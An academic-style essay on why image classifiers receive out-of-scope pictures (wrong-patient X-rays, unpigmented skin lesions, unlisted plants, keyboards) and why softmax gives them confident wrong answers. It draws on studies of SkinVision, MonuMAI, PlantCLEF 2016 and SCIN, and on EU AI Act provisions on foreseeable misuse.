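Wrong-patient errors are rare, but estimates of their rate differ widely. *Interpreting Radiographs with Concurrently Obtained Patient Photographs* cites at least 67 in 1.7 million examinations at a large academic institution, or about 4 in 100,000. Ueda and Morishita (2023), in *Patient Identification Based on Deep Metric Learning for Preventing Human Errors*, cite a misfiling rate of 0.075% for X-rays at a hospital, or 75 in 100,000. Part of the difference may come from how carefully each hospital checked for errors. When one institution began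 photographing patients alongside their portable X-rays, its staff noticed a wrong-patient error within the first 350 examinations and another shortly before the 8,000th. Two cases are too few to establish a rate, but they suggest that some errors had gone unnoticed before.

Detecting such an error requires a second piece of information about the patient, such as an earlier X-ray. Ueda and Morishita trained a network to convert each chest X-ray into a list of 1,280 numbers. A program measures how similar the lists from two images are and accepts the images as the same patient's if the similarity passes a threshold. On a public collection, with the threshold set to make the two error rates equal, the program accepted 2.69% of pairs from different patients and rejected 2.69% of pairs from the same patient. *Deep learning-based patient re-identification is able to exploit the biometric nature*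 reports an accuracy above 95% for a similar comparison, even though patients had aged or their disease had changed between the two images.

These results are impressive but hard to use because the error is so rare. Suppose 75 of 100,000 follow-up X-rays carry the wrong name. At an error rate of 2.69%, the program would find about 73 of them and raise about 2,700 false alarms, or 37 for every error it finds. A different threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more errors. The comparison is also impossible for patients without an earlier X-ray.

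### Prevention at capture

An app can prevent some errors before it sends an image. A framing guide, such as a leaf outline on the camera screen, helps the user aim and discourages pressing the shutter too early, but it does not help when the user chooses a file from the gallery. A preview can be used for both camera and gallery images. It should show the central square that the classifier will receive, because a preview of the whole photograph would not reveal that cropping had removed the leaf. A confirmation step makes the user pause, although someone who has to confirm every picture may soon do so without looking.

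Hospitals provide some related evidence, though it mostly concerns whose image it is rather than what the image shows. American hospitals must check two identifiers, such as a name and a date of birth, before an examination. *Interpreting Radiographs with Concurrently Obtained Patient Photographs* notes that wrong-patient errors continue despite this rule. The check may still prevent some errors.

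Displaying a picture where people are already looking seems to help prevent mix-ups. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* covers 2,558,746 orders for 71,851 patients. Clinicians placed significantly fewer orders for the wrong patient when the record displayed the patient's photograph, and the display required no extra step from them. In a children's hospital system, Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024), in *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, found that clinicians had 40% lower odds of withdrawing an order and placing it again for someone else, a common sign of a wrong-patient error, when the patient had a photograph. Both studies report associations, and patients with photographs may differ from those without. Both also concern medical orders, not image uploads, so they support a large preview beside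 an app's "submit" button only by analogy.

*Lessons Learned in Change Management in Deploying Novel Informatics Solutions* describes how technologists themselves found and corrected misidentified studies using photographs taken together with the X-rays. In at least one case, the photograph also helped them work out whose X-ray it was.

With automated routing, the corresponding check comes just after the scan, while the technologist can still correct the header and perhaps repeat the picture. Filice and Frantz (2019), in *Effectiveness of Deep Learning Algorithms to Determine Laterality in Radiographs*, propose such a check for left and right. The tag for the side of the body was missing in 15% of the 4,619 examinations they collected, and 23 examinations contained images with the wrong side. Their networks recognise the lead "L" or "R" marker in the picture within seconds, so a program could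 alert the technologist before the image enters the archive. Filice and Frantz would accept a few false alarms, since the technologist can dismiss them quickly.

A person can also check each image after routing. In Hawkins and colleagues' hip-fracture project, a staff member judged the quality and relevance of every image before the radiologists saw the model's results. This took about a minute per examination, which was manageable for 200 examinations in 13 weeks. At a minute each, the Mayo Clinic's 10,000 weekly runs would take about 167 hours to check, the work of about four full-time employees.

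## Related images sent because the model's scope is misunderstood

A similar-context input is a picture that is related to a classifier's subject but outside its scope, such as an office block sent to a monument classifier. People who send one usually chose the picture deliberately. They misunderstood what the classifier covers, probably before they opened the camera.

### How users come to expect too much

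An app's name may be the only description of its scope that a user reads, and names tend to suggest a broader scope than the app's labels cover. The monument app is called MonuMAI, short for "Monument with Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence", according to Antequera-Sánchez and colleagues. It identifies four European styles dating from the 8th to the 18th century, and its developers trained it on 1,514 photographs of façades. A visitor couldn't learn from the name that a Hindu temple is outside the app's scope, or that the inside of a Gothic cathedral might be.

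Apps that check for skin cancer have a similar problem. *Algorithm based smartphone apps to assess risk of skin cancer in adults* (Freeman, Dinnes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed nine studies of such apps. Of the six that compared the apps' results with a diagnosis, five tested only for melanoma. This is a sensible priority because melanoma causes up to 75% of deaths from skin cancer, but it makes up only 4% of cases, according to a World Health Organization estimate that the review cites. Someone with a more common skin cancer could reasonably expect a "skin cancer app" to find it. Some of the apps had narrower names, such as Mole Detective and SpotMole, but these names help only users who already know whether their spot is a mole.

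Users may also judge a program as they would judge a person. Somebody who can name 50 breeds of dog can almost certainly recognise a wolf, because people learn about dogs along with other animals. A classifier trained only on those breeds has no label for a wolf. Early success can strengthen users' false belief that a program can handle related images. If an app correctly identifies the styles of five Gothic and Baroque churches, a tourist will probably trust its answer for a Romanesque church more than they trusted its first answer, even though the earlier successes don't show how it handles Romanesque churches.

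These explanations are plausible, but they are inferences from the kinds of pictures people send. Antequera-Sánchez and colleagues do not report asking any senders what they believed.

Even a user who reads everything the developers have written may be misled, because the developers do not fully know the model's scope either. Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, argue that the operational design domain people write down differs from the one a model has learned. In their example, a widely used object detector labelled a picture of street art on a building as a bus. They warn that conditions that are difficult for people, such as fog, are not necessarily difficult for the model. They propose probing the trained model to find where it fails and rewriting the description accordingly, though they are unsure how feasible this is. Until somebody does this,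 a statement of scope records what the developers intended and have tested, which may be more or less than what the model can do.

### A skin app and the lesions people bring to it

SkinVision is a phone app that rates a photographed skin lesion as high or low risk for cancer or a precancerous condition. Smak Gregoor, Sangers and colleagues tested it in a pilot study called AIM HIGH, which the app's maker funded (*Artificial intelligence in mobile health for skin cancer diagnostics at home*, 2023). They offered the app to adults who had contacted one of three Dutch general practices about a suspicious lesion. They excluded lesions that a doctor had already treated or biopsied, but did not otherwise restrict lesion type or body site. The 50 participants therefore had roughly the mix of lesions that patients bring to a family doctor.

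The app produced no assessment for four of the 50 (8%), even when a researcher helped. With so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 19%. Two of the four lesions were on or around the ear and covered by hair. The other two were unpigmented, and the algorithm could not distinguish them from the surrounding skin. Another 24 patients got a result only with help from a researcher, friend or relative, and 19 of them had lesions in hard-to-reach places. Smak Gregoor and colleagues call intended use a major concern and suggest that the technology may never suit some lesions, such as those under hair or in skin folds.

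The four patients in the pilot may not have misunderstood the app, because the researchers had offered it to them. If anything, the pilot shows how little information patients have for judging whether the app is meant for their type of lesion. The app checks lighting, sharpness and contrast before it takes a photograph, but these checks don't cover the type of lesion.

The four failures were also fairly harmless, because a patient who gets no result still has a reason to see a doctor. A false low-risk rating would be worse. Of the 28 patients who had a benign lesion and a low-risk rating, 15 said the rating would have reassured them enough to cancel their appointment. One person who declined to join the study had already used the app on their own, received a low-risk rating and no longer saw a reason to visit the doctor. These people may well have been right, but someone whose lesion the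 app was not built to judge could react the same way.

The studies that Freeman and colleagues reviewed provide little evidence about such lesions because most excluded them. Seven of the nine accepted only pigmented or melanocytic lesions (those arising from pigment-making cells). One of the seven also excluded pictures with hair or more than one lesion, and another excluded lesions on unusual skin surfaces. Freeman and colleagues conclude that the results do not apply to squamous cell carcinoma, which is more common than melanoma, or to amelanotic melanomas, which lack pigment and make up 2% to 8% of melanomas. In most of the studies, clinicians or researchers took the photographs. In one study, visitors to a skin cancer awareness day chose which of their own lesions to have checked, and the app could not evaluate 90 of the 199.

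Two of the reviewed studies suggest how a wider range of lesions affects accuracy. In a set of 144 pigmented lesions, the original version of SkinVision rated 73% of the melanomas as high risk. In a set of 108 lesions with and without pigment, it rated only 26% of the malignant or premalignant lesions as high risk. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first counts only melanomas and the second includes other cancers and precancerous conditions. The developers then recalibrated the app to handle unpigmented lesions. On the mixed set, its sensitivity (the share of dangerous lesions it flagged) rose to 71%, but its specificity (the share of harmless lesions it correctly passed) fell from 75% to 56%.

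More recent publications describe the same difficulty but add few measurements. According to *From ABCD to AI*, apps with a claimed sensitivity of 95% often struggle to reach 80% when laypeople use them, partly because they encounter unpigmented lesions. Poor lighting and differences between phone cameras also contribute, and the figures do not separate these causes. Scope also cannot explain every error. *Advancements in Diagnosis of Neoplastic and Inflammatory Skin Diseases* describes a prospective study of SkinVision in which sensitivity ranged from 41% to 83%, even though the 1,204 lesions were pigmented, the type best represented in the earlier studies.

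Some limits of scope are not visible in the photograph. Aysa, an app that covers almost 200 skin conditions, is designed for users over two. *Efficacy of an Artificial Intelligence App (Aysa) in Dermatological Diagnosis* notes that it therefore could not diagnose infantile haemangioma, a common birthmark-like growth in babies. A parent who sees the app handle many rashes and growths has little reason to suspect this gap. Skin tone may be another unstated limit, since *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set* reports that most apps of this kind were trained on images that lacked diversity in skin tone.

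### The border with novel classes

The two unpigmented lesions in the Dutch pilot might be similar-context inputs, which the app was never meant to judge. But the developers had recalibrated an earlier version to accommodate such lesions, so the two may have been within the app's intended scope but beyond what the model had learned. The same distinction separates the Chinese road signs from the rare European ones in Hodge and colleagues' example. The patients could not have known which case applied to them, and the distinction would not have changed what they did.

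The monument app raises the same question, because a user who sends a picture of an office block (a misunderstanding) and one who sends a picture of a Romanesque church (a novel class) may have made the same mistake. This is a good reason to merge the two categories. Antequera-Sánchez and colleagues also give some support for merging them when they describe their system as a series of filters that narrows the operational design domain to monuments in known styles. On that description, the church and the office block are both outside the domain, and a user who expects a correct label for the church has misunderstood the domain.

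The border also depends on how the developers define the task. If the makers of a dog-breed classifier renamed it a canine identifier, a wolf would count as a novel class instead of a misunderstanding, even though the picture and the model were the same. For the monument app, the developers drew the border by collecting pictures from heritage and general architecture categories on Wikimedia Commons. They then used CLIP, a model that scores how well an image fits a text, to keep the pictures that matched written descriptions closely enough. An office tower that a city protects for its architecture could end up on either side. The filter's remaining errors are concentrated among ordinary buildings with features typical of monuments, such as grand doorways and symmetrical fronts.

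The two kinds of picture call for different work from the developers. There is a case for retraining the classifier on new styles, but not on office blocks. The two kinds also need different filters. To separate monuments from other buildings, Antequera-Sánchez and colleagues trained an ordinary two-class model on examples of both. To separate supported from unsupported styles, they fine-tuned the style classifier itself, using monuments from around the world, so that it would spread its scores evenly over the four labels whenever the style was not one of them. If they had merged the two categories, they could not have used a count of rejected pictures to decide whether to add a style or rewrite the app's description.

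What the user can be expected to notice is, to my mind, a stronger reason than either of these.

Most people can see that an office block is not a historic monument, so a notice saying "historic monuments only" could prevent that upload. A notice listing the four styles would be much less useful, because most visitors who need the app cannot tell Romanesque from Gothic. Senders often cannot recognise that a picture from a novel class is out of scope.

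A picture can fall under both terms. A Romanesque church is both a novel class and a similar-context input if the user who sent it thinks the app covers every style. Developers who have only the pictures can count office blocks and unsupported styles separately, as long as they do not assume that only the office blocks came from a misunderstanding.

### Who is expected to prevent the error

Developers usually describe a model's scope in a statement of intended use. For a downloadable model, this statement is often part of a model card, a short document that describes the model's purpose, test results and unsuitable uses. The readers are mostly other developers. If one of them builds an app on the model and leaves its limits out of the app's description, the app's users won't see them.

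ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, requires manufacturers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. Such misuse is use that the manufacturer did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour, whether deliberate or not. The European Union's AI Act has adopted the idea, and its *Article 3* defines such misuse as use of an AI system in a way that is "not in accordance with its ..." but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. This definition does not require bad intent, so it can cover a patient who photographs the wrong type of lesion or a hospital router that sends a knee X-ray to a chest model.

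Under the same article, the intended purpose depends on the provider's advertising as well as its instructions and technical documents. This matters when a product's name is broader than its label list. If a provider advertises an app for detecting skin cancer but the instructions mention only pigmented moles, a user who submits a photo of an unpigmented lesion has arguably used the app for its advertised purpose, and the provider would have difficulty calling this misuse.

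For systems that the Act classes as high-risk, *Article 9* (European Commission's consolidated text) requires providers to estimate and evaluate the risks that may emerge under reasonably foreseeable misuse. It is less clear whether they must also reduce those risks. One clause limits risk-management measures to the risks of intended use, while a later one calls for reducing all the identified and evaluated risks through design, as far as technically feasible. *Recital 65* (European Commission's edition), an explanatory passage of the Act, supports the broader reading because it says providers should mitigate the risks of foreseeable misuse too. This should not require them to train the system further, but the recital encourages them to consider it.

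Article 9 puts design first, then controls for the risks that design cannot eliminate, and then information and training. For a skin app, the design measure might be a model that handles unpigmented lesions, and the control might be a filter that rejects images of them. Instructions alone would not be enough if either measure were feasible.

The instructions may also not be written for the people who need them most. The EU AI Act's *Article 13* requires them to be "comprehensible to deployers", but Article 3 excludes from that term anyone who uses a system in a personal, non-professional activity. Article 13 therefore requires a skin app's instructions to be comprehensible to a clinic that uses the app, but not to a patient who uses it at home. Other laws may entitle the patient to instructions, and the provider must still evaluate how patients are likely to misuse the app.

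None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. The definitions have applied since 2 February 2025, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as biometrics and employment, and to 2 August 2028 for products covered by the laws in Annex I. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* (2026) confirms that the 2028 date covers medical devices. A system on the market by the relevant date is generally exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards.

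Many image classifiers will remain outside these rules. A monument or dog-breed app does not fit the high-risk categories, and a medical app does only if medical device law requires an outside body to assess it. *Recent Advances in AI-Driven Mobile Health Enhancing Healthcare* summarises a 2021 article which found that many certified health apps were in Class I, the lowest-risk class, where developers certify their own products. SkinVision was registered in that class at the time of the Dutch pilot. Freeman and colleagues expected newer European rules to move such apps into higher classes with independent inspection. That would also bring them under the AI Act's high-risk duties.

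### Whether scope statements change what users do

A scope statement can prevent an error only if the user sees it, remembers it and can apply it to the picture at hand. Anyone can apply "not for children under two" or "not for skin covered by hair". But to apply "melanocytic lesions only", the user must already know part of the diagnosis, just as the owner of an unidentified dog would need to know its breed to check it against a list of breeds.

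The skin-app studies give only indirect evidence on whether people heed such statements. Freeman and colleagues found that all the apps carried disclaimers saying that their results were only a guide and could not replace healthcare advice. Yet more than half of the reassured patients in the Dutch pilot said they would have cancelled their appointments. This suggests that a result on the screen can influence people more than a general warning does, but the pilot did not test the warning's effect, and Smak Gregoor and colleagues do not report whether the patients had read it. A disclaimer about how far to trust a result also differs from a statement about which lesions to photograph.

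Asking users a question when they take the picture may work better than relying on a statement they read weeks earlier or never read. One of the studies in Freeman and colleagues' review added questions about the lesion's appearance and symptoms to the recalibrated SkinVision app. With the answers included, sensitivity on the mixed set rose from 71% to 80% and specificity from 56% to 78%. The questions were meant to improve the risk rating, not to enforce the app's scope, but the result suggests that patients can supply useful information that the photograph lacks. An app could ask whether the patient is under two or whether hair covers the lesion, and decline to continue if either answer is yes.

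A developer could measure the effect of a scope statement by showing it to a random half of new users and comparing how many in each half send an out-of-scope picture first. If 5% normally do so and the statement halves that rate, the experiment would need about 900 users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. MonuMAI has had more than 3,500 participants, so even a fairly small public app could run this test.

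## How the distinction fares on real submissions

Pl@ntNet is an app and website that identifies plants from photographs. Users of its mobile apps submitted 2,328,502 queries in 2015, and nobody checked what most of them showed. The 2016 edition of PlantCLEF, an annual contest for plant-identification programs, used a selection of these pictures as its test. The networks in the contest are long out of date, but the organisers had botanists look at what people had sent, which few developers do publicly.

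Earlier editions of the LifeCLEF plant identification contest had used only pictures that users chose to share and other users helped to identify. The organisers turned to the raw search logs to find out whether a program could track invasive plants from pictures that people submit anyway (Goëau, Bonnet and Joly, 2025, *Plant identification in an open-world (LifeCLEF 2016)*). They gave contestants 113,205 training photographs of 1,000 species from western Europe and warned that many test pictures would show none of these species and some might not show a plant at all.

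For pictures without an agreed species name, the botanists could enter a name or invent a tag. They labelled 1,821 pictures that went into the test set and created 144 new tags for content outside the 1,000 species. The tags included non-plant objects, legs or hands, animals, food, vegetables, mushrooms, artificial plants, cacti, garden plants such as roses and geraniums, and "UVO", short for "Unidentified Vegetal Object". *Bluefield (KDE TUT) at LifeCLEF 2016 Plant Identification Task* (Hang, Tatsuma and Aono, 2016) also mentions a table and a computer keyboard, the same kind of object as in the well-known Plant Village app example.

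About 1.1% of the tagged queries showed people, and the organisers removed these for privacy. If the same share held for all of 2015's queries, users sent Pl@ntNet roughly 25,000 pictures of people that year. The true number could be lower, because botanists short of time may have tagged pictures of people before pictures of plants they didn't recognise. Some of the people may also have been standing beside the plant the user wanted to identify.

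### Why 42% is not a natural rate

Of the 8,000 test pictures, 3,367 (42%) showed something outside the 1,000 species. This percentage depends on how the organisers assembled the set. They took the 4,633 pictures of known species from queries that users had already shared and identified together. They then added 1,546 pictures to the botanists' 1,821, drawing them at random from queries with a species name from outside the western European flora. Goëau and colleagues warn that the share of such pictures in a real stream of queries could be much higher.

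*Crowdsourcing Biodiversity Monitoring* (Joly, Goëau and colleagues, 2016) gives different numbers for the same contest. It reports that the organisers started from 30,000 random queries, three botanists labelled 4,951 of them using 82 new tags, and 3,482 pictures in the final set were outside the 1,000 species. Neither paper explains the discrepancy. If the new tags went only to pictures the botanists labelled themselves, about 70% of those pictures were outside the list. Joly and colleagues also report that the share can reach 80% when Pl@ntNet launches a version for a new country.

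Even a true rate of this kind would measure gaps in a species list, and only some of those gaps reflect user error. Pl@ntNet covered 6,180 species in 2016 and had released a version for the flora of Guyana the previous October. Somebody who photographed a tropical tree may have used the app as its developers intended. The picture became "unknown" when the organisers cut the list to 1,000 species for the contest.

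### How the programs coped

The organisers scored each program by its mean average precision. For every species, they listed the pictures the program had assigned to it, in descending order of confidence. At each correct picture, they calculated the share of the list down to that point that was correct, and they averaged these shares to get the species' average precision. If a species has two correct pictures and they top the list, its average precision is 1. If a keyboard comes between them, it falls to 0.83 (the average of 1 and 2/3), and if the keyboard comes first, it falls to 0.58 (the average of 1/2 and 2/3). An out-of-scope picture therefore lowers the score more when the program assigns it with higher confidence. The final score is the mean of the average precisions over all the species.

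Eight research groups submitted 29 sets of results. The best scored 0.742 on the full test set and 0.827 when the organisers left out the unknown pictures. Goëau and colleagues then removed pictures of known species until these made up only a quarter of the set, and no program scored above 0.45. That left about 1,100 pictures of known species, roughly one per species, so the exact scores are probably not very stable. Some fall was inevitable, because with as many unknown pictures as before and fewer pictures of known species, an unchanged program will produce lists with a larger share of errors.

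The winning team, Hang and colleagues, tried to reject irrelevant pictures but rejected very few. For each species, they found the lowest raw score among its correctly classified training pictures. They rejected a test picture only if it scored below the minimum for all 1,000 species. This removed 195 pictures, and lowering the thresholds by 9% reduced that to 69. The winning entry used the lower thresholds, so it caught at most about 2% of the 3,367 out-of-scope pictures. Most of the team's advantage came from adding up the scores of photographs of the same plant, which raised the result from 0.611 to 0.742.

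Stricter rejection usually lowered scores. A Belgian team discarded answers below a confidence threshold, and as it raised the threshold from 0.15 to 0.20 to 0.25, its score fell from 0.703 to 0.692 to 0.669. An Australian team's score dropped from 0.629 to 0.367 when it added a threshold. This is probably because a threshold also discards difficult pictures of known species. But when Goëau and colleagues raised the share of unknown pictures, the Belgian team's strictest threshold did better than its most lenient one. The best threshold therefore depends on the share of unsuitable pictures among real submissions, which cannot be learned from an artificial test set.

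In *Open-set Plant Identification Using an Ensemble of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Mehdipour Ghazi, Yanikoglu and Aptoula (2016) tested how much unrelated pictures lowered their score. Removing 90 obviously non-plant pictures by hand raised it from 0.736 to 0.737, while removing all the unknown pictures raised it to 0.807. Most of the loss must therefore have come from unlisted plants and from objects that were harder to spot. This fits the team's observation that confidence was especially unreliable for unlisted plants, while non-plant objects often got low confidence scores. Tables scored higher because they resemble some plant stems.

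But the unrelated pictures did matter for the task that had prompted the contest. On the 26 potentially invasive species alone, removing the 90 pictures raised the team's score from 0.683 to 0.703. The team also tried automatic removal, using a second network trained to separate plants from other things. They rejected a picture only if this network classified it as a non-plant and the main classifier gave it a low score. This worked about as well, scoring 0.704. With so few species in the average, a few confidently mislabelled objects can noticeably change the score.

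Goëau and colleagues conclude that none of the contestants' rejection methods made the programs more robust to unknown pictures. Joly and colleagues are slightly more positive about the plant/non-plant network. When they required at least 95% precision on the invasive species, because biologists need very reliable records, only the run with that network could return any results. It found only about 40% of the invasive plants.

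### Sorting the botanists' tags

Some of the tags are easy to sort into the two kinds of accidental input, at least if the senders acted in good faith. Legs, hands and non-plant objects are dissimilar-context inputs. Garden roses, cacti and wild plants from other continents are novel classes, and they are also similar-context inputs if their senders thought the classifier covered them. Several other tags are harder to place.

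No species name is correct for an artificial plant, and training on more species would not change that. Unlike a garden rose, it should never be added to the species list. It still seems best to count it as a similar-context input, because it is made to look like a plant and its sender may well have believed it was real, so it is related to the task in a way that a table is not. The most useful answer would be that the plant looks artificial.

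Mushrooms are not plants, but people find them on the same walks and may expect a plant identification app to name them. Whether they count as related depends on how broadly the developers define the superclass around plants. "Living things" would include mushrooms, but also dogs. If the superclass is "things a walker might look up in a field guide to plants", dogs are excluded and mushrooms are debatable. Food raises a similar problem, because a tomato on the vine is part of a plant, and it is not obvious at what point between growing and being served it stops being one.

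A photograph that a botanist tags as an animal, because that is its main subject, may also show a plant that the classifier can identify. Bourel, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *Pl@ntNet machine-to-machine identification service with Pl@ntNet API*, deliberately sent Pl@ntNet 2,424 photographs of one wasp species to find out which plants it visits. The service detected a flower in 1,633 of them. Among the pictures that experts had also labelled, it named the flower's genus correctly about 88% of the time.

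Some of the unidentified vegetal objects may belong to one of the 1,000 species but be too blurred, too distant or too young for a botanist to name. These would be degraded images of a subject within scope, but the contest counted them as unknown.

### A list that keeps growing

Pl@ntNet started with 800 species and reached 6,180 by 2016. *Cooperative learning for biodiversity monitoring*, a set of slides by Bonnet, Joly and colleagues from November 2024, puts its coverage at 53,000 species, and Bourel and colleagues now put it at 85,000. That is about a quarter of the more than 350,000 plant species on Earth, though probably a much larger share of the plants that people photograph. Many of the cacti and tropical plants that counted as unknown in 2016 are presumably on the list today, so its growth has reduced the similar-context inputs. It has not reduced dissimilar-context inputs such as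 hands and tables, which are still not on the list.

A longer species list can also make identification harder, which gives developers a reason to keep narrower models. Bourel and colleagues tested two of Pl@ntNet's models on photographs of plants in Switzerland. The worldwide model named the right species first for 86.4% of the photographs, and the central European model did so for 87.9%. Programmers who use the service in their software can choose between such models. If a programmer chooses the European one and a user photographs a tropical houseplant, the picture may be out of scope again, even though Pl@ntNet as a whole covers the species.

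The service now also reports whether it has detected a plant in the picture. These reports could be used to keep a running count of unrelated submissions, but Bourel and colleagues do not publish one. They report that 4.5% of requests from other software failed between 2024 and 2025, but give no causes. Requests can fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the picture, so this figure is not a rate of wrong images.

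### Skin photographs from volunteers

The Skin Condition Image Network (SCIN), a collection by Google and Stanford University, provides a rate of wrong images among real submissions, although its contributors were donating pictures to researchers, not asking a classifier for an answer. *Crowdsourcing Dermatology Images with Google Search Ads* (Ward, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes how the project showed advertisements to adults in the United States who searched on their phones for terms such as "rash pictures". People who clicked could consent to upload up to three photographs of their skin problem. The project received 5,749 submissions in about eight months, and reviewers judged 118 of them (2.1%) to be spam or to show no skin condition.

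The number of genuine submissions that were out of scope depends on what "out of scope" means. In *SCIN*, Google's announcement of the collection, Rao (2024) writes that a further step excluded images "out of scope" for the dataset, but does not give a number. Ward and colleagues list only two further exclusions, 267 duplicates and 331 submissions that might have shown children or pornographic content, which left 5,033 for release. Rao's phrase therefore seems to refer to the 331, or about 6% of the genuine submissions. The team excluded none for showing the wrong type of skin condition, and it kept the submissions that dermatologists could not diagnose and labelled them as such.

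SCIN thus gives a figure for unrelated pictures but none for related ones, because it accepted every skin condition. Growths, benign or malignant, make up less than 5% of the collection, while rashes, infections and contact dermatitis make up more than 70%. If all the contributors had sent their photographs to an app that checks only growths for cancer, over 95% of the submissions would have been similar-context inputs. This is an extreme case, since someone with a sudden rash may not choose a cancer app, but it shows that the rate depends strongly on what the classifier covers.

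The 2.1% is probably lower than the share of unrelated pictures that a public app would receive. Only 6.4% of the people who clicked on the advertisement completed a submission, and the consent form must have put off many who were just curious. Contributors also could not get an amusing diagnosis by submitting a picture of a keyboard. The share of true accidents within SCIN was below 2.1%, because the 118 rejected submissions include spam, some of which people must have sent on purpose.

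### What visitors sent to the monument app

MonuMAI's users did want an answer from a classifier. The app has collected more than 11,700 photographs. Among the unsuitable ones, Antequera-Sánchez and colleagues describe pictures with no monument in them and pictures of sculptures and other artworks, ordinary buildings, and monuments in styles the app does not cover. Other pictures were blurred, rotated or badly cropped. Some users deliberately sent misleading pictures, in which reflections or repeated patterns caused the app to detect architectural elements that were not there.

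These uploads include examples of all four categories in the taxonomy by Antequera-Sánchez and colleagues, which is good evidence that the categories occur in practice. However, the test set can't be used to estimate how common each category is. Of its 6,354 images, 5,316 (84%) are out of distribution, but the researchers selected the images by hand and added others from Wikimedia. Three of the four out-of-distribution groups contain between 1,467 and 1,550 images each, which suggests that the researchers balanced them deliberately. The examples they show from the most distant group include a handwritten digit and close-ups of textures, which few sightseers would probably send.

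Labelling 1,000 uploads chosen at random from the 11,700 would not take long, and would give a useful estimate of the share of each type, accurate to within about three percentage points. Some uploads would be hard to label, as some were for the botanists. For example, a statue is part of the monument if it is on the front of a cathedral but not if it is in a museum, and a tightly cropped photograph may not show where it is.

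### Cause and distance

In all three collections, the senders' intentions are inferred from the pictures. Even the deliberate tricks at MonuMAI are uncertain in individual cases, since a visitor might photograph a church reflected in a shop window simply because it looks attractive. Joly and colleagues surveyed Pl@ntNet's users and received 719 replies to about 20,000 emails. Of the respondents, 88% used the app for recreation, mostly in gardens or on walks, which helps explain the garden roses. But the survey, as they describe it, was about how and why people used the app, and they report no answers about unsuitable pictures.

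The logs may contain better evidence. Pl@ntNet's users can submit several photographs of one plant as a single observation. If an observation contains two pictures of an orchid and one of a shoe, the user almost certainly included the shoe by accident. If a user submits only pictures of furniture for a week, they more likely misunderstood the app's scope or were curious about the result. None of the contest papers reports analysing logs this way.

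The senders in the table below are therefore invented, but each picture is of a type that appeared in the contest. The classifier covers only the contest's 1,000 species, including the wild orchid that the sender in the top row wants to identify.

| Cause | Unrelated to plants | Related to plants |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | The user presses the shutter while lowering the phone and sends a picture of their own legs. | The user taps the wrong thumbnail and sends a garden rose. |
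| Misunderstanding | A user thinks the app can name any object and sends a table. | A gardener thinks the app covers cultivated plants and sends a garden rose. |

The two roses could be the same photograph, though their senders would need different help.

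## Why the classifier gives a confident wrong answer

Whether a garden rose reaches a plant classifier through a slip or a misunderstanding, the classifier processes it like any other picture. Its last layer computes a raw score for each label on the list, which can be any positive or negative number. A function called softmax then converts the raw scores into positive numbers that add up to one. With K labels and raw scores z₁ to z_K, the output for label k is

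p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(z_K)),

where e is about 2.718. Developers usually take the largest output as the classifier's confidence and display it as a percentage.

### A keyboard with 95% rust

Suppose a crop-disease classifier has only three labels, and somebody sends it a photo of a leaf with rust and then one of a keyboard. The raw scores in this table are invented.

| Label | Raw score for the leaf | Raw score for the keyboard | Softmax output for either picture |
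|---|---|---|---|
| Rust | 12 | 2 | 95.4% |
| Blight | 8.5 | −1.5 | 2.9% |
| Healthy | 8 | −2 | 1.7% |

For the keyboard, e² is 7.39, e^(−1.5) is 0.22 and e^(−2) is 0.14. These add up to 7.75, and 7.39 is 95.4% of that. Each raw score for the leaf is ten higher, which multiplies all three powers by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. This factor cancels in the division, so both pictures get the same outputs. The keyboard provides little evidence for rust, but rust still gets a high output because there is even less evidence for the other two labels and softmax depends only on the gaps between the scores.

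The 95.4% therefore measures how well the rust label fits compared with the other two, not whether any of the three fits. It means roughly that if the picture shows a leaf with rust, a leaf with blight or a healthy leaf, it is probably the leaf with rust. The closed-world assumption is that every picture meets this condition, and a picture of a keyboard does not.

The raw scores do not measure fit reliably either. Training lowers the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the output for the correct label. Adding ten to every raw score changes neither the outputs nor the loss. A raw score of 2 is therefore low only compared with the scores this classifier usually gives to leaves.

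Training also tends to widen the gaps between raw scores, because the loss keeps falling as the correct label's output approaches 100%. This can continue after the network classifies every training picture correctly. If the keyboard's raw scores doubled to 4, −3 and −4, the confidence would rise from 95.4% to 99.9%, although the keyboard would look no more like a rusty leaf.

Letting all the outputs be low at once, instead of making them add up to one, does not necessarily make out-of-distribution pictures easier to detect. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, trained some networks this way by treating each label as a separate yes-or-no question. On average, methods based on these networks were worse at detecting out-of-distribution pictures than methods based on ordinary networks. A likely reason is that both kinds of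 network learn from the same pictures and labels, and so learn only features that help to separate the listed classes.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* gives the example of a classifier trained to distinguish cats from dogs. If an airplane happens to have a feature that distinguishes the two, the classifier may label it with high confidence, even though it looks like neither animal. Pictures that resemble a training class cause a different problem. In one of the paper's experiments, a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks computed largely the same features for dogs as for cats, because nothing in its training required it to tell them apart. A detector that measured distance from the training features rated a dog as more unusual than a picture from a training class only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

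### Scaling an input

The gaps between raw scores can in theory grow without limit. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs) in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. A ReLU is a very common component that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. For almost any input to such a network, multiplying all the input's values by a large enough number brings the confidence arbitrarily close to 100%.

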